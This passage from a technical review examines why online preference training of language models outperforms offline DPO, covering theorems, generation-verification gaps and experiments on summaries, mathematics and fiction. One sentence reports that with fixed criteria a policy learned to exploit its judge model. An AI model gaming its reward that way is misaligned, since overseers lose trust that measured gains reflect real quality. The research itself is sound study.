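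The online arm was a mild form of online training. The policy generated its samples once, before training, instead of continuously, and the researchers used DPO rather than a policy-gradient method such as PPO. This makes the comparison clean, but the result is weak evidence of how much full reinforcement learning would gain.

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already found a similar gap on four preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used IPO, a relative of DPO, again with the same loss for online and offline training, and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the cloned model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. They tried many hyperparameter settings for offline training and only one for online, which if anything favoured offline training.

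Since the theorems predict no gap, at least one of their assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found none sufficient.

### Feedback on the model's own samples

Tang and colleagues concluded, after testing other explanations, that on-policy sampling itself is what matters. Neither the limited variety of the offline data nor the quality of its answers convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training. The gap persisted with a loss that does not compare pairs and with larger policies. Offline training made policies better at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but worse at writing answers. Offline training did improve when the dataset contained answers close to what the starting policy would write, a setup that resembles the first step of online training.

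Swamy and colleagues answer this with the data processing argument rather than an experiment. They add that, given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy by dynamic programming without sampling, and they ask how the samples help.

The objection is sound, but the samples could still be useful in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible texts of 53 tokens, too many for any exact calculation. A real optimiser has to learn from a selection of texts, and the policy's own samples show where it currently puts its probability. Tang and colleagues may well be right that on-policy data is necessary in practice, though they leave open why it helps.

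### Staying close to the reference model

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers a more specific mechanism. Measuring the KL penalty requires samples from the policy, because the penalty is an average over the policy's own traces. DPO uses only the recorded answers, so it cannot measure how far the policy has moved on other answers.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The data contain only comparisons between the first two, which the first always wins, and the reference model never produces the third. A policy that gives the answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the loss does not depend on the third answer. PPO would never return this policy, because giving the third answer any probability makes the KL penalty infinite. PPO instead gives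 the first answer a probability of 1.

Song and colleagues object that such examples need raters who never disagree, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite gap in reward. They prove a separation between the methods with bounded rewards. DPO can guarantee a good policy only under global coverage, which requires that, for some constant C,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy π and every answer y. Since π could put all its probability on one answer, the reference model has to give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. For 53-token texts, C would have to be at least 10²⁴⁹. The online method needs the inequality to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, which it can enforce by sampling. Even then C can be large, so the guarantee is useful only when the reference model covers nearby policies well.

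This theory led to a hybrid method called HyPO. It runs DPO on the recorded pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the policy only to measure and limit the KL divergence. On the same summarisation task, HyPO beat DPO on win rate and stayed closer to the reference model. Online samples can therefore help even when no reward model scores them.

Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote that paper, accept that regularisation contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains the whole gap. DPO with the missing penalty added still performs worse than full online training. Some methods with no explicit penalty, such as SimPO, perform well, and online training also performs better on tasks where staying near the reference model matters little. They also point out that both arms of their own experiment used the same regulariser.

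That last point is weaker evidence than the incomplete success of the added penalty. Song and colleagues argue that the same formula controls the policy less well when the data are offline, so using it in both arms does not ensure equal regularisation.

Later work supports a regularising effect, but on forgetting rather than on performance at the new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that on-policy reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the base model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it. In those experiments, staying close helped the models trained with reinforcement learning keep more of their earlier abilities, but they performed similarly to the SFT models on the new task.

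### An easier optimisation problem

Perhaps both methods can reach the best policy, but offline training has more trouble finding it. Xu and colleagues argue that the policies PPO can return are a subset of those that minimise the DPO loss, and often a desirable one. An offline optimiser can therefore stop at a poor solution that online training would have excluded. Swamy and colleagues reply that this work compared DPO with PPO, which changes the loss as well as the data. Their own experiment used the same loss for both methods, and they see no reason why online samples should make it easier to minimise than the same number of offline samples.

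They also consider whether samples scored by the reward model might help by reducing the computation needed for training, even if they add no information. Filling in more squares of a sudoku similarly makes it easier to solve, although the original clues already determine the answer.

If so, adding more of them should raise the win rate further. The researchers added prompts from the cloning dataset, sampled summaries for them and ranked the summaries with the reward model, which nearly tripled the online training data. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger, and both gains are well within the noise.

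This is evidence against a benefit that keeps growing as samples are added, but the first batch may already have provided all the benefit available. The check without GPT-4o also showed that offline training had missed a policy that scored better on the objective, and imperfect optimisation is one possible reason.

Optimisation may matter more in reasoning than in summarisation. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis et al., 2026) proves that a simplified language model can efficiently learn parity, the task of deciding whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones, through next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning, provided that long demonstrations are not exponentially rare in the training data. The paper reports the same pattern in Llama models trained on mathematics problems. Writing a short summary doesn't require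 a comparable chain of steps, so the tripling test cannot rule out such an effect in reasoning.

### More varied data for the reward model

The best public reward models train on a wider range of data than developers typically use for DPO. A reward model may be better at learning from answers that many different systems wrote. In the first version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues agree that this must be true for some problems, and give the example of a maze. A reward model only has to learn that routes reaching the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every square.

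The summarisation dataset also contained answers from many policies. To test whether this variety mattered, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which the cloned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. If variety explained the gap, the narrow dataset should have shrunk it. After offline DPO on the new pairs, the model won 56.8% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this to 65.2%.

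The result is less clear-cut than those two figures suggest. Online DPO starting from the cloned model reached only 58.8%, so its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues expected this, since both arms now trained on the cloned model's own summaries and differed mainly in who labelled them. But it also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when its data resemble the policy's own output. The further online round gained 8.4 points, but Swamy and colleagues report no second pass of offline DPO to compare it with. In the main experiment, such a pass had added 2.5 points. Varied data does not seem necessary for a gap between online and offline DPO, though it may widen one.

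### Better judgement of unfamiliar answers

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argue for the fifth explanation in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They say that online training has an advantage when the answers with the highest learned reward lie outside the preference data. Suppose that raters consistently prefer the shorter of two summaries, and that the best summary would be shorter than any they saw. A reward model may correctly extend this preference to even shorter summaries. Online training can then move towards them step by step, with the reward model scoring each new batch, while offline training uses only the recorded summaries.

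This works only if the reward model judges unfamiliar answers better than the policy would, and Swamy and colleagues found that it does. They trained three kinds of scorer on the same preference data: a global reward model, a local one, and the local one with DPO's reference model included. They first measured the likelihood each scorer assigned to raters' choices in held-out pairs, where guessing would give 0.5. At the smaller size, the global model scored 0.593, the local one 0.567 and the DPO version 0.526. At the larger size, the figures were 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545.

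These likelihoods depend on how confident a scorer's predictions are as well as on how well it ranks answers, and DPO's small β (0.05) pulls its predictions towards 0.5. The second test avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. The researchers sampled up to 25 summaries per post and had GPT-4o judge the summary each scorer rated highest. With enough samples, the scorers ranked in the same order as before, whether the summaries came from the cloned policy or the offline DPO policy.

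Swamy and colleagues therefore do not reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete. The global model was already better on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, which may be why it was also better on unfamiliar answers. But this does not explain why it was better on the familiar pairs, when all the scorers had the same architecture, starting checkpoint and data. They favour the sixth explanation, that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a policy for writing them and so takes less data to learn.

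## Whether checking an answer is easier to learn than producing one

The sixth explanation rests on an old idea in computer science that checking an answer is easier than finding one. "Easier" can mean that checking takes less computation, that a simpler function can do it, or that a learner needs fewer examples to learn it. Researchers often conflate these meanings. Only the third would explain why a reward model makes better use of the same preference data, and neither of the first two guarantees it.

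### Less computation

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. To check a proposed route through 20 points, a program confirms that the list names each point once and that a link joins each point to the next, which takes about 40 simple operations. Finding a route is much harder. There are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible orders. Better algorithms avoid trying them all, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of points.

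This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in at most a fixed power of the problem's size in steps. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but the question was still open in December 2026. If they do differ, no fast algorithm can find Hamiltonian cycles in every network, because such an algorithm would also give a fast solution to every other problem in NP.

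Swamy and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that, on some tasks, a network of moderate size can check answers but not produce them. Strictly, their argument needs a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, because a neural network of fixed size is more like a circuit for inputs of limited length than a single program for inputs of every length. P and NP also classify problems by their hardest cases, which a typical mathematics problem may not resemble.

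### A simpler function

The argument about simplicity comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to do this for an agent that acts optimally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes their view that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a few weights on speed, lane position and collisions might describe good driving, whereas a policy has to specify the steering in every situation. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

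In the maze example from the previous section, a verifier takes fewer bits to specify than a policy. A grid of 5 × 5 cells has 40 places where a wall can stand between neighbouring cells, and the goal can be any of the 25 cells. A verifier depends only on the walls and the goal. If the maze has exactly three walls, there are 9,880 ways to place them and 25 × 9,880 = 247,000 possible verifiers, so identifying one takes about 18 bits. A policy assigns one of four directions to each of the 24 cells other than the goal. That gives 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible policies, so identifying one takes 48 bits. If the goal moves, one fact in the verifier changes, but the policy may have to change at many cells.

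The verifier is simpler than the policy here only because there are few walls. If each of the 40 positions could have a wall or not, specifying a verifier would take about 45 bits, almost as many as specifying the policy.

In a reasoning problem, the maze would usually be part of the question. The verifier is then the same short rule for every maze, which checks each step against the drawing and confirms that the last cell is the goal. The policy has to turn the drawing into directions, which requires a search. A standard search algorithm visits each of the 25 cells at most once, so finding a route also takes little computation, although the function that finds it is more complicated than the check.

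### Fewer examples

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prove how many examples are enough to learn a verifier that reads a solution step by step and reports the first faulty step. The learner chooses from a finite set H of verifiers, one of which is always right. Its training data are solutions, some correct and some not, each with a label that gives the position of the first mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new solutions from the same source, provided that the number of examples is at least

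m = (1/ε) · (log|H| + log(1/δ))

The proof works by counting candidates, as does the proof of the horizon-free bound for cloning. For the maze with three walls, setting ε and δ to 0.05 gives about 310 examples. The same argument gives about 730 for the 4²⁴ policies, with demonstrated routes as the examples, so learning the verifier takes fewer than half as many.

But the formula depends on the number of candidates and has no term for computation. Given unlimited time, a learner that has found the right verifier can also produce answers, by trying every possible answer and returning the first one the verifier accepts. This may be too slow to be practical, but it needs no further examples. For Hamiltonian cycles, we already know both the rule for checking a route and a slow method for finding one, so neither task requires any examples. A task that takes less computation therefore does not necessarily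 need fewer examples. In the maze, each of the 247,000 combinations of walls and goal determines one best policy, given a fixed rule for ties. A learner that considered only those policies would also need about 310 demonstrations. Whether training against a reward model has this effect is discussed in the next section.

Swamy and colleagues raise a related objection to the argument from simplicity. Ng and Russell implicitly assume there are far fewer possible rewards than policies. But with language models, the reward model usually has the same architecture as the policy and is often at least as large. The learner then chooses from about as many verifiers as policies, so the bound is the same for both.

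Learning to check answers can even take more examples than learning to produce them. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a single problem, for which all but one of the possible solutions are correct. Suppose there are 1,000 possible solutions. A clone that has seen one correct solution can keep repeating it. A verifier that must never accept the wrong solution has to reject every solution whose label it has not yet seen, and in the worst case it rejects 999 correct ones. If the verifier may accept a wrong solution once, it makes at most one mistake in total, because it can accept every solution until it makes that mistake.

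Demonstrations contain only correct solutions, which can make a verifier much harder to learn. Balcan and colleagues (2025) prove that a verifier that learns from random correct solutions, and must never accept a faulty one, can need a number of examples proportional to |H|, the number of candidate verifiers, instead of log|H|. With a million candidates, that means about a million examples instead of a few hundred. The number grows only with log|H| if each problem has few correct solutions and the data list them all.

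Long solutions do not give verifiers an advantage over generators either. For infinite classes, the bound for verifiers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but earlier work had found the same for generators that apply one rule at every step. Balcan and colleagues note that in one special case, an algorithm for learning either a verifier or a generator can be used to learn the other.

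A simpler function does need fewer examples if the learner prefers simple functions. Suppose the learner considers every possible function and chooses the one with the shortest description among those that fit the data. If the right function takes b bits to describe, a standard result replaces log|H| in the bound with b · log 2. The 18-bit verifier and the 48-bit policy then need about 310 and 730 examples, as before, even if the learner chooses from equally large sets. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks have such a preference. They list several possible reasons, including the training algorithm and the architecture, without choosing among them, and warn that counting arguments often predict the behaviour of deep networks badly. So only experiments can settle whether checking takes fewer examples.

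### Learning to check by checking

Learned verifiers, like cloned policies, can suffer from compounding errors because their decisions affect what they see next. When a verifier rejects a step, the generator tries another and may write something it otherwise would not have. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues compare two ways to train a verifier. A cloned verifier trains on records of an expert verifier working with the generator. An interactive one makes its own decisions during training, and the expert corrects them.

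The theorem separates soundness errors (accepting a wrong step) from completeness errors (rejecting a correct one). It uses the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that a class of verifiers can label in every possible way, and which replaces log|H| for infinite classes. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which any verifier cloned from m records either has a soundness error of order d/m or rejects correct steps at a rate that does not fall as m grows. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m but leaves the completeness error at about d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 100, reaching a soundness error of 0.1% takes on the order of 100,000 records with cloning and 1,000 with interaction. With 1,000 records, though, the interactive verifier would still reject correct steps on about 10% of problems.

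In this construction, the generator often proposes a particular faulty step, but only after the verifier has wrongly rejected a correct one. The expert never rejects a correct step, so its records almost never contain the faulty one, and the clone does not learn to reject it.

The clone in this theorem copies an expert's verdicts, not worked solutions, so the result shows that interaction can help a verifier learn. It does not show that verifiers need fewer examples than generators.

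Balcan and colleagues also show how much a good verifier can add to a weak generator. Suppose the generator writes a correct next step half the time when all the previous steps are correct. It then completes a correct 20-step solution with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries every rejected one, the generator needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. Soundness errors matter more because accepting a wrong step ruins the solution, while rejecting a correct one often only means another try.

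### Gaps in mathematics and puzzles

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence on mathematical reasoning in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school problems, and trained verifiers to judge whether a model's solutions were correct. For each test problem, the model wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one. This method solved significantly more problems than fine-tuning alone and benefited more from additional data. The comparison does not isolate how easy checking is to learn, because the verifier trained on judgements of the model's own attempts and had many solutions to choose from at test time.

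Two later results on model size conflict. *TinyGSM* (2023) found that, on the same kind of problem, enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while enlarging the generator by the same amount raised it by 5.1. If checking required only a simple function, the extra size should have helped the verifier little. On summaries, however, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples about as well as one the same size as the policy. The results may differ because checking arithmetic requires redoing much of it, while judging a summary does not require similar work.

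*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure the generation-verification gap. A model writes 128 answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and a filter keeps those with high scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 40% of the answers to a question are right before filtering and 52% after, the gap is 12 points. The relative gap divides this by the percentage of answers that were wrong before filtering, so here it is 12/60, or 20%. In most of the experiments, the same base model wrote and scored the answers, without any further training.

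On grade-school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under almost any scoring method, although they could solve some of the problems. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. A larger verifier widened the gap for a given generator, while a larger generator narrowed it for a given verifier because its mistakes were harder to spot.

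The gap also varied greatly between tasks. The table gives percentages for three Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions (a set of factual questions) and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (parameters) | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

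The sudoku results suggest that computational complexity is not a reliable way to predict a model's abilities. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard to solve but easy to check, yet the two smaller models could not check well enough to gain anything. The largest model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that most models probably saw mathematics being checked during pretraining, but not sudoku.

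A positive gap shows that a model can recognise some correct answers more reliably than it writes them, but not how many examples it needed to learn either ability. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers to grade-school problems.

### Gaps in factual recall and writing

Checking can be easier to learn than producing even for factual questions, where one might expect no difference because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models for the fact and, separately, whether a proposed answer was right. The models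 consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with further passes, though it persisted throughout in one of the smaller models.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that checking takes less training, because the same model learned both abilities from the same sentences. Checking accuracy could be well above 50% while production accuracy was still near zero, so the result is not explained by guessing, which gives 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an open one. However, the experiment measures training in repeated passes over the same sentences rather than in new examples, and it tests single facts, which require no reasoning.

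Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning effort made little difference to how well models gave or judged answers. These results can be consistent with the near-zero gap on Natural Questions, because Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, including mistakes the models were inclined to make, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers.

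The quality of a story is a matter of taste, and a reader can recognise a good story without being able to write one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. When a model chose the best of several of its own stories by comparing them in pairs, a separate judge model preferred the chosen story to a single sample more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

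The researchers then used these comparisons as a reward. A frozen copy of the starting model compared each story with the others in its group on one criterion at a time, such as plot, and the story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a criterion, which received half the total weight. When they instead used a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, progress soon stalled as the policy learned to exploit the judge, a problem discussed in a later section. The trained models' win rate over their own base models rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, where 50% would mean no improvement. Human readers preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to its base version in 70.5% of comparisons.

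Motwani and colleagues attribute the rise to a gap that widens with scale. Their best-of-N results fit this explanation, but the win rates measure how much training helped, and larger models may simply respond better to training. Factors other than size also seem to matter, since a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%. The study covers fiction and health advice, not mathematical reasoning.

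### Good solvers that check badly

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that models that had learned to solve problems often could not check solutions. This suggests that checking is not easier in every sense. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO in two ways. One version got a reward for correct answers, and the other got a reward only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. Both ran for 1,000 steps, with labels from a program that compared answers with known ones.

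The table shows how accurately each version judged another model's solutions, and what share of problems it solved on average across six benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
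| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training models to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to check answers and made the middle-sized model worse at it. Training models to check answers improved their checking at every size. These models also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and with shorter reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve.

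These results are evidence against using a strong solver to judge its own work without training it to do so. They are weaker evidence about how many examples a model needs to learn checking, because the models trained to solve never received a reward for checking. The asymmetry may also shrink as models get larger. At 7 billion parameters, the largest size Chen and colleagues tested, training to solve improved checking almost as much as training to check did.

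## How a simple reward model narrows the search for a policy

In the maze with three walls, a learner that considered only the best policy for each arrangement of walls and goal would choose among 247,000 policies instead of 4²⁴. Swamy and colleagues argue that training against a reward model restricts a language model in the same way. The first stage fits a reward model to the preference data and tends to find a fairly simple one. The second stage searches for a policy that is optimal for that reward. The procedure can therefore produce only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches every policy the network can represent.

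The hypothesis assumes that the reward behind the raters' choices is simpler than its optimal policy, and that the reward model needs fewer examples to learn simpler functions. If both assumptions hold, a reward model can help without adding any information about what raters want, because it rules out most policies in advance and so reduces the data needed to choose among the rest.

### A small example

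Suppose a model has to summarise ten posts by choosing from four ready-made summaries for each. A policy picks one summary per post, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. Suppose also that raters care about only one of five features, such as length or the number of names, and want as much or as little of it as possible. Then there are ten possible rewards, and at most ten policies are optimal for at least one of them.

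If a rater never contradicts herself, finding her favourite among four summaries of a post takes at least three comparisons, so learning the policy separately for each of ten posts takes at least 30. But a comparison on any post rules out every reward that would have favoured the summary she rejected. If there are 16 possible rewards and each comparison halves the number remaining, four comparisons leave only one, which determines her favourite summary of every post.

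The example exaggerates the benefit, because a real network applies some of what it learns from one post to the others even without a reward model. The restriction to ten policies can also do harm, because all ten may be wrong if raters weigh two features against each other.

### The theorem

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the smaller set of policies. Let R_sim be any subset of the reward models. Each reward r in it has a soft-optimal policy, which gives every answer the probability exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x), as in the equivalence theorems. Let Π(R_sim) be the set of these policies. Now fit the reward in R_sim that makes the raters' choices most probable, and run soft reinforcement learning on it. The result is the policy in Π(R_sim) that maximises

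Σ log σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x))

over the recorded pairs.

A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(y | x) = r(x, y) − log Z(x), where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, log Z(x) cancels, as in the derivation of DPO, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their rewards. Each reward therefore fits the raters' choices exactly as well as its soft-optimal policy does, and the best-fitting reward leads to the best-fitting policy among those that are soft-optimal for some simple reward.

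The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and leaves out the reference model. It also requires Π to contain the soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim. The first version of the paper required this only for the fitted reward, but it also required the log-probability under the best policy in the subset to belong to R_sim. This second condition, which the ICLR submission drops, is demanding because the log-probability includes log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and may be complicated even when r is simple.

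The theorem holds for any subset, large or small, and does not involve sample size. It does not prove that training finds a simple reward, or that finding one takes less data. Those claims depend on the hypothesis's two conditions, which only experiments can support.

Swamy and colleagues describe the hypothesis in terms of "proper learning". A proper learner must return a member of the class that is assumed to contain the target, while an improper learner may return something outside it. Here the class is Π(R_sim). The two-stage method returns a member of it, but DPO can return any policy in Π. Improper learning sometimes takes less computation, but it can need many more examples if the class it searches is much larger. Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way to confine a search to Π(R_sim) other than fitting a simple reward and then optimising it.

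### Why token scores can be harder to learn than rewards

In soft reinforcement learning, each reward function has one optimal policy, which determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this correspondence to treat a policy as a reward model. The correspondence does not imply that a policy and a reward model are equally easy to learn.

Swamy and colleagues reply that converting a reward into a policy is much harder than the reverse. The scores that a soft-optimal policy gives to possible next tokens form a soft Q-function:

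Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(x, y))

The sum covers every complete answer y that begins with the text in state s followed by token a. The policy chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Even the first token's score depends on every way the answer could continue. For a 53-token summary and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that sum has about 10²⁴⁴ terms.

For example, suppose the task is to choose some of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 so that they add up to 8. The model goes through the list and writes "in" or "out" for each number. A correct answer earns a reward of 5 and any other answer earns 0. Computing the reward takes a few additions and a comparison.

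The only correct answer is 3 and 5. Eight answers begin by leaving out 2, and one of them is correct, so "out" has a score of log(e⁵ + 7), or 5.05. None of the eight answers that include 2 is correct, so "in" has a score of log 8, or 2.08. The policy therefore leaves out 2 with probability 0.95. If the target changes to 9, the only correct answer is 2 and 7, and the two scores swap. This changes only one number in the reward function, but getting the first token's scores right requires knowing whether the correct answer includes 2. For long lists, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

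Converting between token scores and a policy takes only a logarithm or an exponential, but deriving either from a reward requires solving a planning problem. DPO fits the token scores directly, so it has to learn the solution to that problem from the preference data.

This also explains how the hypothesis can be compatible with the equivalence theorems. Those theorems compare the sets of best solutions, and a limited dataset usually leaves many solutions tied for best. If networks are biased towards simple functions, a reward model will tend towards a simple reward, whereas DPO will tend towards simple token scores. The two methods can then reach different solutions within the same set.

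### Tests on summaries

Small reward models picked the best of several sampled summaries about as well as larger ones did, which is some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Swamy and colleagues also found that making the reward model larger than the policy brought no discernible gain, while making the policy larger improved the results.

A larger reward model did not help, which fits the idea that a small network is enough to represent the reward. But noise in the human labels could have caused the same result by limiting the model's accuracy, so the test is indirect.

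The hypothesis also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each time adding a round of online training to a policy already trained with offline DPO. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments on ordinary summaries.

| Task | Measure | Offline DPO | After an online round |
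|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, human labels | Win rate (%) | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary summaries, GPT-4o labels | Win rate (%) | 56.8 | 65.2 |
| Two-word summaries | Win rate (%) | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| Summaries scored by word overlap | ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

Two-word summaries are easier to write than ordinary ones. If an answer is a single token, the policy can be computed from the reward by exponentiating and normalising, with no planning, and a two-word answer is close to that case. GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, chose the better one in each pair and judged the results. The online round added only 1.3 points for two-word summaries, compared with 9.6 and 8.4 for ordinary ones.

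The gain may also have been small because the researchers sampled the 25 summaries for each prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps a model close to its most likely tokens. Because each summary was only two words long, many of the 25 may have been identical, leaving the reward model little to rank.

The other test makes judging harder because it scores summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in the same order, in the model's summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model sees the reference. A perfect verifier would need a table of the reference summaries, and anyone with that table could copy the right one. The online round did not help in this test. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score to 0.358, so the policy still had room to improve.

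Another possible explanation for this result is that the learned reward model was too inaccurate to help, because the exact wording of an unseen reference is partly unpredictable. Swamy and colleagues would count this unpredictability as part of what makes the reward complicated, but it would also be a problem for any method that relies on a learned reward.

The gap of 10 to 12 points that persisted on smaller fractions of the preference data is harder to interpret. If the reward model helps by reducing the data needed, its advantage should eventually shrink as data accumulate, and Swamy and colleagues predict that it would vanish with unlimited data. They suggest that their dataset is far too small to show this, and that the reward model may grow more complicated with more data while remaining simpler than its optimal policy. That is possible, but if the hypothesis is compatible with a constant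 gap over the range tested, this experiment provides little support for it.

Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations or work by software agents, but they did not test this.

### Limited models and limited data

A policy network may also be unable to represent the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses this possibility, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The table shows how the two-stage method compares with offline DPO, depending on what each model class can represent.

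| | Reward models include the true reward | Reward models do not include it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies include the best one** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policies do not include the best one** | Two-stage method at least as good | Either can win; equal if the two classes match |

When the policy class is limited but the reward class is not, the two-stage method learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy in the class. DPO can produce a worse policy because it selects the one that best fits the raters' choices, which may not have the highest reward. Shi and colleagues link this case to the generation-verification gap, but it differs from the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policies for simple rewards. More data should eventually remove an advantage that comes from a narrower search, but not one that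 comes from a limited policy class.

The constant gap of 10 to 12 points fits a limited policy class at least as well. However, Shi and colleagues construct a case where the policy class is limited and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to help it. Since Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss in both arms, a limited policy class does not by itself explain their result. Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can beat both other methods when the policy and reward classes match and neither is adequate. But their proof assumes fresh labels that follow the raters' true preferences, whereas the new labels in the summarisation experiment came from the learned reward model.

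Shi and colleagues also prove how error depends on sample size, which the theorem of Swamy and colleagues does not cover. In their task, answers have d features, but only k of them affect the reward. The policy class and the reward class can each represent their target. With n preference pairs, DPO has an error of at least order d/n, while a reward learner restricted to k features has an error of order k · log d / n, up to logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000, k is 10 and n is 100,000, these come to 0.1 and about 0.0009, ignoring constants. A more practical estimator, which penalises large weights instead of limiting how many are nonzero, has an error bound of order √(k · log d / n), or about 0.03.

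As the hypothesis requires, a reward learner can need far less data than DPO, because DPO expresses the reward through a policy, which can destroy this sparse structure. But *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) points out that the proof uses an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method chosen to suit this reward. Developers don't normally know in advance what kind of simplicity to look for.

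### Checking without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues also challenge part of the hypothesis. They compare explicit reward models, which Swamy and colleagues call global, with implicit ones, which score an answer by β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit models predicted raters' choices better, and argued that this was because a policy used as a scorer has to learn something as complex as a generator. But Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can check answers perfectly without being able to produce them.

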